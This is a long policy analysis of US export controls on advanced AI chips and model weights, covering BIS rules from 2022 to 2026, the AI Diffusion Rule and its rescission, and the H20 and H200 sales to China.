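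BIS responded by presuming that certain advanced chips need a licence unless their designer is approved or authorised. An approved packaging company could also overcome this presumption by checking the product. BIS relied on facts that are harder to misrepresent, since a foundry knows which manufacturing process it used and can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company.

This brought back part of the customer-based approach that BIS had moved away from in 2022. Foundries could not always tell whether a chip met the technical limits, so BIS had them check the designer again. This time they had to decide whether they could trust what the designer said about the chip, rather than find out whether the designer worked for the Chinese military.

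BIS wrote that the risk was "not hypothetical" and that it had observed persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. This evidence directly supports checking chip designers, but it does not show whether the models trained on those chips would be militarily useful, which BIS also needed to establish.

### From military AI to frontier models

The new justification depends on the premise that the abilities of a powerful general-purpose model carry over to weapons design, cyber operations and military planning. BIS never stated this premise in full. Supporters of the 2022 ban can rely on it too, but BIS's stated reasons for that ban did not depend on it.

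The premise is more plausible for some of the harms BIS listed than for others. Programming skills plainly matter in cyber operations, and military staffs summarise reports, translate documents and compare plans much as civilian offices do. It is less obvious that a large general model would guide a hypersonic missile, because guidance has to react almost instantly on the weapon itself, and a small model built for that purpose may do it better. BIS listed target recognition and missile guidance alongside cyber attacks without distinguishing what kind of model each would need.

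The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered little public evidence that frontier models would improve weapons. In October 2023 it cited the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment from that February, which said that China sought to surpass American military power and was rapidly improving its AI. The assessment also warned that China's AI could "expand beyond domestic use", but BIS's fuller account in the foundry rule shows that this passage concerned repression abroad and exports of surveillance technology. These statements support a claim about China's intentions but not about the military value of frontier models, and BIS did not cite a test in which such a model had improved a weapon.

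The agency may have had better evidence that it kept secret. It said it had drawn on the intelligence community as well as public sources, and officials would have good reason not to publish what they knew about Chinese weapons. Outside readers cannot give much weight to evidence they haven't seen, but its absence from the Federal Register does not prove that officials had none.

A public commenter on the 2022 rule said that Chinese military systems mostly used older chips made in China, and that the controls would have little effect on these. BIS accepted that some weapons might not need the most advanced chips, but replied that hypersonic missiles did, as did the supercomputers used to design weapons of mass destruction and other advanced arms. BIS was mainly repeating its earlier argument about weapons laboratories, and it gave no reason to think that a language model was dangerous.

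Even if abilities carry over, an older model may be good enough for tasks such as translation. The case for withholding the newest models is strongest for tasks where a small advantage matters a lot, such as finding a software flaw before an opponent repairs it. BIS did not say which of its listed uses fell into this category.

The premise is also hard to reconcile with BIS's assurances about civilian companies. In the October 2023 rule, BIS said it wanted to restrict trade without "impairing trade for civil applications". That claim is fair for gaming chips, which BIS mostly left unrestricted, but much harder to defend for chips used to train large models, because the chip limits cannot distinguish a model for customer service from one with "capabilities of concern".

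Officials continued to describe the purpose of the controls as military. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the updated rules kept a "clear focus on military applications". The release discussed AI in warfare and surveillance but left out the new reason for the controls, since it did not mention frontier or foundation models.

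Raimondo described the goal more broadly to reporters the same day. She said it had always been to limit China's access to chips that "could fuel breakthroughs in artificial intelligence", according to Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023). She added that AI could do great harm in "the wrong militaries", and denied that the controls were meant to impair China's economic growth. Her claim that the goal had not changed is partly fair, since BIS had written in 2022 about limiting China's ability to develop AI. But BIS had tied that aim to particular uses, and a breakthrough in AI is not a military use.

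In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a defence conference that if a company redesigned a chip in a way that "enables them to do AI", she would control it "the very next day" (Martin, 2023, *'We cannot let China get these chips'*). She was asking Congress for more money for BIS, so she had a reason to sound tough. Nvidia had by then designed the H20, which certainly enabled Chinese companies to do AI, and BIS left it uncontrolled for the rest of her time in office. That decision fits a policy of restricting the training of the largest models better than a policy of restricting all Chinese AI.

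## January 2025: deciding where in the world frontier models may be trained

A ban on chip sales to China still lets companies train the largest models almost anywhere else. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, which was meant to determine where that training could happen. It capped most countries' imports of advanced chips and placed the first US export control on the weights of AI models. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

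BIS, as quoted in King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), wanted companies to store the weights of the most advanced American models abroad "only under stringent security conditions", and to build the large clusters that train such models in places with a fairly low risk of diversion or misuse. Jake Sullivan said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". In a fact sheet, the White House added the commercial aim of having the world's AI run "on American rails".

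Earlier chip rules had restricted sales that might help the Chinese military or Chinese AI companies. BIS now also limited sales to India, Poland and Switzerland, which it did not regard as adversaries.

FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces the start of the preamble, where BIS described nearly the same dangers as in December 2024, including powerful cyber operations, mass surveillance and non-experts making weapons of mass destruction. The last danger fits a worldwide rule better than a restriction on China, because a terrorist group could steal or misuse a model kept in any country. BIS cited the US intelligence agencies' threat assessment of February 2024 and a Department of Homeland Security report. Both are official judgements about what AI might make possible, which are weaker evidence than a test in which a model helped someone build a weapon.

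### Three groups of countries

BIS required a licence to send chips above its main limits to any country, and then set different terms for three groups:

- The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy as many chips as they wanted under a licence exception.
- Most other countries could each import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. BIS would normally approve applications up to that amount and refuse them afterwards.
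- China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial.

Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) places about 120 countries in the capped group and only 10 of the 27 European Union members among the allies. A capped country could double its allowance by signing an agreement to align its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

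Some chips did not count towards the cap. Each year, a customer could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The White House claimed that the overwhelming majority of orders fell below this level, especially those from universities and medical institutions. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that weaker chips such as the H20 did not count either, though a buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100.

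Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* points out that a company in an allied country could not use the exception if its parent company was based outside the group. An Indian company therefore could not avoid India's cap by opening a data centre in Japan.

### Approved data-centre operators

Companies that ran large data centres could apply to BIS for approval, after which they no longer needed a licence for each shipment. They had to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, and report twice a year on where their chips were.

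A company from the United States or an allied country could get "universal" approval to build anywhere except the embargoed countries. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its controlled computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and at least 750,000 in the United States and allied countries combined. It could still install 70,000 in Malaysia, and these would not count towards Malaysia's cap. One American company could have more computing power in Malaysia than the cap allowed for all unapproved buyers there combined. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the percentages let American companies keep investing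 in most of the world while the most critical data centres largely stayed in the United States and its closest partners.

Companies from other non-embargoed countries could apply for "national" approval in one country at a time. The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) lists their allowances, which rose from a TPP of 633 million in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS set these amounts one generation behind what it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models. Sullivan had rejected this kind of sliding scale in 2022 as too generous to competitors, but BIS now applied one to companies in friendly countries.

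Operators with either type of approval also needed BIS's permission before training a closed model outside the allied countries with 10²⁶ operations or more, or renting out their chips so that a company from outside those countries could train such a model.

### What a national cap would have allowed

Dividing 790 million by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives about 49,900 chips. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a CSIS paper, estimates that they would have cost roughly $1.25 billion. If a country connected all of them in one cluster and ran them at 40 per cent of their peak speed, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take:

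T = 10²⁶ / (49,900 × 9.895 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) = 5.06 million seconds, or about 59 days

The table applies the same formula to the other allowances.

| Allowance | TPP | H100s | Days to complete 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's licence-free purchases in one year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 1,720 |
| National cap | 790 million | 49,900 | 59 |
| National cap doubled by agreement | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 29 |
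| Nationally approved operator, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 29 |
| Nationally approved operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 9 |

The cap would have made it difficult in practice for a country to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, but would not by itself have prevented it. All unapproved buyers, including hospitals and banks, would have had to share the 49,900 chips, and the country could have acquired them only as fast as BIS approved licences.

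The cap would have become much tighter as frontier models grew. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the computing power American developers used for training was increasing fivefold each year. At that rate, a developer that used 10²⁶ operations for a training run at the start of 2025 would use 2.5 × 10²⁷ for one two years later. The same 49,900 H100s would take four years to complete that later run.

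About 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s have the same total speed as 50,000 H100s and would finish the smaller run in the same 59 days. Harithas cites the lower chip count as another reason the cap would have shrunk, but the total computing power is unchanged. A capped country would have fallen behind because developers elsewhere could keep adding computing power.

The caps of 120 countries add up to a generous total of nearly six million H100s, but most of these countries had no plans to buy close to 49,900 chips. The limit mattered mainly to the few planning large data centres, such as Malaysia, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

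### The first control on model weights

Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would still need chips to run the model, but not the chips needed to train one, so BIS could not fully control who had frontier models by controlling chips alone.

The rule therefore required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models to any country. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. The requirement covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. Companies based in the United States or an allied country could store these weights without a licence in any sufficiently secure facility outside the embargoed countries. Companies based elsewhere needed a licence, and their applications faced a presumption of denial.

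BIS also claimed authority over some models that foreign companies trained abroad, by extending the foreign direct product rule from factories to data centres. In the new rule, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, BIS treated a foreign installation of controlled chips as the plant that produced a model's weights. If an Indian company trained a large enough closed model on H100s in India, it would need a US licence to transfer the weights even to another Indian company, and BIS would presume against granting one.

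Developers could avoid these controls by publishing a model's weights, because US export rules do not cover published technology. At the time, King & Spalding knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. A Chinese company could therefore have raised the US threshold by publishing a good enough model.

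The exemption made sense, since there is little point in restricting a private model when anyone can download one that is just as good. But it exposed a weakness in the stated purpose, because a non-expert who wants help with a weapon can use an open model as easily as a stolen one. Protection from that danger therefore depended on developers of the best models choosing not to publish them.

### The assumptions behind the rule

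BIS assumed that chips were reaching China through third countries. The problem was real, since BIS had already seen shell companies and intermediaries evade its earlier rules. Harithas interprets the caps as an admission that the United States could not check every data centre and so had to reduce the surplus that smugglers could draw from. That is a reason to limit sales to trading centres with weak controls, but a poor reason to give 120 very different countries the same cap.

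Smugglers could have exploited the allowance for small orders. Thirty front companies each buying 1,700 H100s in a year would together have exceeded a national cap. BIS excluded distributors from the allowance, required certificates from buyers, and wanted advance notice of any shipment equivalent to about 200 H100s. These measures would have given it good records, but someone would still have had to notice that a customer was not who it claimed to be, which had been difficult since the Chinese military university NUDT started buying under another name.

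The caps also made sense only if a developer needs a large cluster to train a frontier model. Anthropic defended this assumption by citing scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers increase model size, training data and computing power. A week after BIS issued the rule, DeepSeek, which had far fewer chips than its American rivals, released a strong model called R1. Anthropic replied that DeepSeek had bought 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and that DeepSeek's founder had called the embargo on high-end chips his main constraint. Harithas likewise thinks China still lacked the computing power to run models at scale.

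Finally, BIS needed partners to accept limits in return for access. At first, partners would have had little choice, because Huawei was one or two generations behind Nvidia and could not supply enough chips. Companies seeking national approval also had to show that they were removing Chinese chips and network equipment from their data centres. Harithas notes that many countries had installed such equipment because it was cheap, so they would have had to pay to replace it before receiving any extra chips.

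He doubts they would have accepted this for long. He expects that some capped countries would have built a more modest AI industry of their own, less dependent on Washington. The exemption for published weights would have encouraged them to use open models, which Chinese companies published most actively. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) also predicted that the rule could have the opposite of its intended effect.

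### Objections and answers

Chip and AI executives said the rule would hold back development, according to Morrison Foerster. Nvidia argued the rule would weaken American competitiveness without reducing any threat. Oracle, which builds data centres around the world, predicted Chinese suppliers would take much of the market. Both companies expected to lose sales, so their warnings need some independent support.

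The figures Harithas cites from the research firm SemiAnalysis weaken the broadest of these warnings. More than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States, and more than three-quarters was in the United States and the allied countries, so the industry as a whole already met BIS's 50 and 75 per cent requirements. The requirements could still have hurt a company with unusually large plans elsewhere, and they would have stopped American companies from moving abroad for cheaper power.

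The European Union objected that the rule capped chip sales to some of its members but not others. The European Commission argued that selling chips to any member was an economic opportunity for the United States and no security risk. The division was awkward because the EU is a single market, where a French company may want to build a data centre in Poland. Poland and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy, and Harithas thinks they would have resented being in the capped group.

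The capped countries disliked having their AI development limited. Malaysia, one of them, was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026. One counterargument was that hardly any of these countries would have trained a frontier model anyway. Harithas replies that a country can more easily accept being unlikely to train one than being forbidden to. The National Law Review criticised the single cap because it gave India and the Solomon Islands the same allowance and would have been hard to administer.

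The White House answered that BIS would speed up most trade. Small customers would need no licence, and a trusted company could get a single lasting approval to build data centres around the world. This was a fair reply for large American cloud companies and university laboratories, but it did little for a Malaysian or Polish company that wanted to build its own large data centre.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the fullest public case for the rule in April 2025. It argued that any delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries, and that data centres might move abroad as solar panel and battery manufacturing had. One weakness in the solar comparison is that an American company can own and control a data centre in Malaysia, whereas Chinese companies own most of the solar industry. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the rule, because the caps would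 have hindered possible competitors.

Anthropic also credited the framework with some benefits that came from older rules. It wrote that the framework would freeze China at the current technology threshold while everyone else's chips improved, but BIS's 2022 and 2023 rules had already done this. The new rule could only add limits on chips leaking to China and on developers training models in capped countries.

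Much of the disagreement is about how soon AI will become decisive. Anthropic expected extremely powerful systems as early as late 2026 or 2027, and believed that the first country to build them would gain a decisive advantage. Harithas accepted that the United States might reasonably offend its partners if it had only two or three years. But he thought the rule was too heavy-handed, and could defeat its own purpose, if the United States wanted to influence the world's AI for decades.

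### The decision not to enforce the rule

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would formally rescind it in a later regulation. Companies had been due to comply from 15 May, which was also the deadline for public comments, of which BIS (2025) records 67. The National Law Review had not expected the Trump administration, which had many officials hostile to China, to reverse course on AI export controls soon.

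BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons for the rescission: the requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, and treating dozens of countries as second-tier would have damaged diplomatic relations. Complaints from Europe and the capped countries make the diplomatic reason credible. The claim about innovation was a prediction, and since nobody ever had to comply with the caps, there is no evidence of their effect on companies.

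Neither reason contradicts what BIS said in January about the danger. A model could help someone make a biological weapon even if the rule meant to prevent this was expensive and unpopular. BIS did not say that the intelligence agencies had exaggerated the risk, that chips were not being diverted, or that a frontier model trained in a capped country would be harmless.

Jeffrey Kessler, who now ran BIS, called the Biden policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" but promised to keep American AI technology "out of the hands of our adversaries". On the same day, BIS warned companies about letting Chinese developers use American chips to train and run models. The new administration therefore still saw a danger in Chinese access to computing power, but it rejected caps on how much friendly countries could have. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations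 for Companies* (2025) explains that the decision made it possible to work on AI with countries that the caps would have limited.

The administration's view of the other danger, that a criminal or terrorist group might obtain a frontier model, is harder to establish. The January control on model weights addressed that danger more directly than the caps did. BIS stopped enforcing that control too, without mentioning it in the May announcement. The agency promised to replace the rule but did not say whether the new one would cover model weights.

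## 2025 and 2026: selling chips to keep China dependent on American technology

Two months after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, Trump administration officials began to argue that selling China certain chips would make the United States safer. They still wanted to keep the best chips from Chinese companies, but they thought those companies should buy American chips at least a step behind, so that Huawei would lose customers and Chinese developers would keep relying on American suppliers.

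### The H20 reversal

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to stay just under BIS's limits, because buyers might use it in Chinese supercomputers. On 14 July Nvidia announced that it would soon resume sales, after the government signalled that it would grant the licences.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the change on CNBC the next day. According to Quartz, he said China could build its own chips, and the United States wanted to stay one step ahead so that China would keep buying American ones. He said the aim was to sell enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". He called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called it a "deprecated chip" and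 said it was important to take market share from Huawei.

A technology stack is a set of chips together with the software that developers use to program them. A team that has written programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, must rewrite and retest much of its code before it can use Huawei's chips. The more code the team writes, the more work it takes to switch, so selling a chip today makes the next sale easier. Huawei meanwhile loses the income and customer feedback it needs to improve. Critics of the 2022 ban had warned that it would push these customers to Chinese designers, and officials now used much the same reasoning to defend sales.

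Lutnick also gave a reason unrelated to dependence. Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025) quotes him linking the sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China. Neither reason addressed the government's April concern that buyers could put H20s into supercomputers, which still applied in July.

In a letter of 18 July, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) reminded Lutnick that he had said at his confirmation hearing that he wanted to stop China "using our tools to compete with us". It also claimed that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers could produce. This is wrong by BIS's measure, by which Huawei's best chip was nearly as powerful as the H200 and far more powerful than the H20. The claim is more plausible for running finished models, where the H20's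 fast memory helps.

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) did not reject dependence as a goal. In August it proposed a "rolling technical threshold", which would let American companies sell chips up to marginally better than the best that China could make in commercially useful numbers. Lutnick had also talked about staying a step ahead of Chinese chips, but he compared the H20 with Nvidia's other products. The committee's threshold would rise only when Chinese manufacturers improved, however fast Nvidia did. Because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, the committee also wanted to hold China's total computing power to 10 per cent of America's, a limit Lutnick had not mentioned.

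### From 15 per cent to 25 per cent

In August 2025 the administration added a condition that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the permitted sales. President Trump described this as payment for letting them sell. It had no obvious security purpose, since it did not make the chips any less useful to Chinese laboratories.

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China (Fortune, 2025). The government's share rose to 25 per cent. Trump wrote that the policy would "protect National Security, create American Jobs, and keep America's lead in AI", and that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips were not part of the deal (The Express Tribune, 2025). Officials presented the decision as a compromise between a complete ban and unrestricted sales. Albergotti (2025) described it as a way to keep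 American technology the worldwide standard.

In the same post, Trump complained that the Biden administration had forced companies to spend billions on "degraded" products "that nobody wanted", as reproduced in *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25* (TrumpDailyPosts, 2025). The H20 was such a product, yet in July his commerce secretary had hoped to make Chinese developers addicted to it.

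The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, so the decision cut the gap with Nvidia's best chip of 2025 from 23.6 times to about 3.5 times. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the gap shrank from about six years of progress to about two and a half. Lutnick had promised the fourth-best chip, but the Reuters report *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (ARY News, 2025) called the H200 Nvidia's second best.

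The government collected its 25 per cent as an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to import the chips into the United States, pay the tariff and then send them on to China, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* explains. The government may have chosen this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports.

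### The January 2026 rule

On 15 January 2026 BIS turned the decision into a regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that met two technical limits:

- A TPP below 21,000, more than four times the level at which a data-centre chip needs a licence.
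- A total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, was well below both limits. BIS now counted memory bandwidth, which its earlier chip rules had not covered, but it set the limit high enough to permit a better chip than the H20.

In the preamble, BIS cited the security benefits of leading in AI and the need to keep America's technological superiority. It did not mention Huawei or the hope that Chinese developers would keep using American hardware, but officials made that argument in their statements. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, claimed that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

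BIS also described a much smaller lead than Jake Sullivan had wanted in 2022. It wrote that the conditions on sales should ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", which, read literally, would allow China to match the United States.

The new policy covered only chips exported from the United States. A distributor that sent H200s straight from Taiwan to Shanghai still faced a presumption of denial, as did a Chinese company that wanted them for a data centre in Malaysia. Each exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers needed. An independent American laboratory then had to run tests in the United States on a sample from every shipment, to confirm that the chips were no faster than the exporter claimed.

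The 50 per cent limit is more generous than it sounds, because under the regulation BIS compares the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau with the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers since its launch. If American customers had bought two million H200s, China could receive one million, even if the Americans had since moved on to newer chips. But Blackwell sales don't raise the H200 allowance, so China's share of all computing power could still be small. The committee's 10 per cent limit, by contrast, would have counted every chip in both countries.

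### Military customers again

BIS required exporters to confirm that the chips were not for military or military-intelligence users, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Organisations on the Entity List could not take part in the sale or use the chips remotely. The buyer had to describe how it screened its own customers, and the exporter had to give BIS a list of any Chinese companies that would rent the chips.

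BIS was again asking sellers to separate military customers from civilian ones. In 2022 it had said that military-civil fusion made this harder, and had restricted chip sales to every buyer in China. The January preamble does not mention military-civil fusion or explain why telling these customers apart had become easier.

The new conditions improve on the old ones because they cover models as well as chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, it and its customers may not give a military user remote access to anything trained on the chips. They also may not transfer a model's weights to anyone the exporter has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. These conditions address the case of a company that trains a model in its own building and sells it to the air force. They also seem to prevent a cloud company from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s, although Chinese companies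 publish many of their best models. BIS didn't explain how it would detect a breach in a data centre in China.

BIS approved chip sales to some of China's largest technology companies. In November 2026 Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing data (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The Straits Times reported in *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) that BIS approved sales of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had requested. These included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD.

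By the time Mast released the data, all four companies were on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they accounted for 31 per cent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

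The dates weaken his criticism somewhat. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* explains that the Pentagon had listed Tencent in January 2025 but did not formally relist the other three until June 2026, after briefly adding and withdrawing them in February. When the sales were approved, only Tencent was on the list, and it accounted for 17 per cent of the chips. The Pentagon's list is also separate from the EAR's definition of a military user, so BIS could lawfully approve a sale to a listed company. But two government departments disagreed about whether these companies were military, while BIS expected exporters to know whether they were.

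BIS seems to have used some discretion, since it approved only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips requested for Alibaba. It is less clear how carefully it reviewed the applications. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). According to a committee summary reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), Nvidia's chief lawyer testified that Alibaba and ByteDance had edited the proposed sale conditions and that he had passed on their views to US agencies. Commerce replied that it had long discussed conditions with applicants and that the final ones protected national security. Nobody has shown whether Commerce accepted the companies' changes.

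Indirect sales also became a problem again. In October 2026 a blacklisted Chinese university closely linked to the PLA bought H200s, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. The chips may not have come from a licensed shipment, because smugglers were also selling H200s in China. If they did come from one, the conditions failed as BIS's earlier rules on military customers had.

### Whether Chinese buyers would stay dependent

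Lutnick hoped to keep Chinese companies as customers. But Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese leaders found his remark "insulting" and that officials told technology companies to stop ordering the H20. China had already been trying for years to move away from foreign chips, and the remark probably sped up that effort.

Beijing treated the H200 in much the same way. By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy it, but Nvidia had delivered none. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Kessler had reason to give a small number because he was facing critics of the approvals, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also reports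 negligible deliveries, even as more buyers got licences.

Deliveries grew after China began to issue its own import licences case by case. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that companies had to keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy outside the mainland. By early November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and another 600,000 were held in Hong Kong without import approval, according to Reuters' sources cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

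The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed H200s and related chips to China for the quarter that ended in October, and much less for the quarter before. At $25,000 a chip, roughly the price of an H100, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the sources overestimated its size.

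Chinese companies wanted more American chips than Beijing let them have. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier. CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker, export-compliant Nvidia graphics card, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Lutnick was therefore right that developers valued the American stack, but he had assumed that they would decide what to buy, when Chinese officials could overrule them.

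In July 2026 those officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. This was close to the worst outcome for the American policy. Chinese companies would use Nvidia's chips for training, which BIS had spent three years trying to hinder, while Huawei and its Chinese rivals kept the market for chips that run models, which Sacks wanted to take from them.

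Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The article, by a former congressman who opposes new controls, blames the Biden-era restrictions for giving Huawei this opening. That may be partly right, but Huawei's sales grew in a year when Washington was offering Chinese companies a much better Nvidia chip, the H200. Supporters of sales can fairly answer that Beijing let in too few H200s to really compete with Huawei's products.

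Buyers also had a practical reason not to rely on American suppliers. The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, and in November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping even the H200s that Washington had approved. In the state-run Global Times article *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, Chinese trade expert Huo Jianguo said of export restrictions that the United States "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". Chinese state media have an interest in promoting domestic chips, but his description fits the record. Dependence gives Washington power only if it can threaten to cut off supplies, and each threat gives Chinese companies another reason to pay for the switch to Huawei.

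### Whether the permitted chips matter for frontier training

Officials could describe the H20 as fairly harmless because it was poor at training large models. The H200 is much better at training them. A company that would need about 670,000 H20s for a large training run could finish in the same time with about 101,000 H200s, which is fewer than BIS approved for Tencent alone.

The table shows how long different numbers of H200s, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, would take to perform 10²⁶ and 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. The larger number is the size of a frontier training run at the start of 2027 if the growth cited by Anthropic continued.

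| H200s in one cluster | Days for 10²⁶ operations | Days for 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000, as several companies had obtained by November 2026 | 292 | 7,310 |
| 150,000, as BIS approved for Tencent | 19 | 487 |
| 200,000, the reported upper limit on China's import approvals | 15 | 365 |
| 879,000, all the chips BIS approved by May 2026 | 3 | 83 |

No Chinese company could have put all 879,000 chips in one cluster, because BIS divided them among many buyers and some were AMD chips. But in less than three weeks, Tencent could have trained a model at the threshold that Biden's officials chose for special attention. The H200s that arrived were far too few for the largest models of 2027, more because of Beijing's import limits than because of anything BIS did. If American officials relied on Beijing to limit the number of chips, they could not also count on the sales to make China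 dependent.

Supporters reasonably answer that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest Rubin chips, so American developers would stay ahead as long as they bought more and better hardware. BIS sought little more than such a lead in its January preamble. But a lead does not address the fear of what a Chinese model trained with 10²⁶ operations could do for an army, because the danger of that model does not depend on whether an American company has a better one.

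### Whether lost sales weaken American companies

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made the commercial case for years. He put it more generally in his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), saying that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". The argument is that if American companies lose customers abroad, they will have less money for research and their competitors will have more.

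Nvidia's recent accounts show little sign of this harm. The $2.4 billion from China was about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She also said that BIS's new restrictions on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies would not reduce total revenue, because so many other customers were waiting for chips. The investment bank Jefferies, however, predicted that those restrictions could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That estimate mostly concerns data centres outside China, so it reveals little about the value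 of H200 sales inside the country.

The January rule weakens the revenue argument. An exporter may sell to China only if American customers are not waiting for its advanced chips and do not need the factory capacity. When demand is as high as Kress described, few sales should meet those conditions, and Nvidia can sell its output elsewhere anyway. Chinese revenue would matter much more in a slump, when Nvidia had chips to spare and needed money for research.

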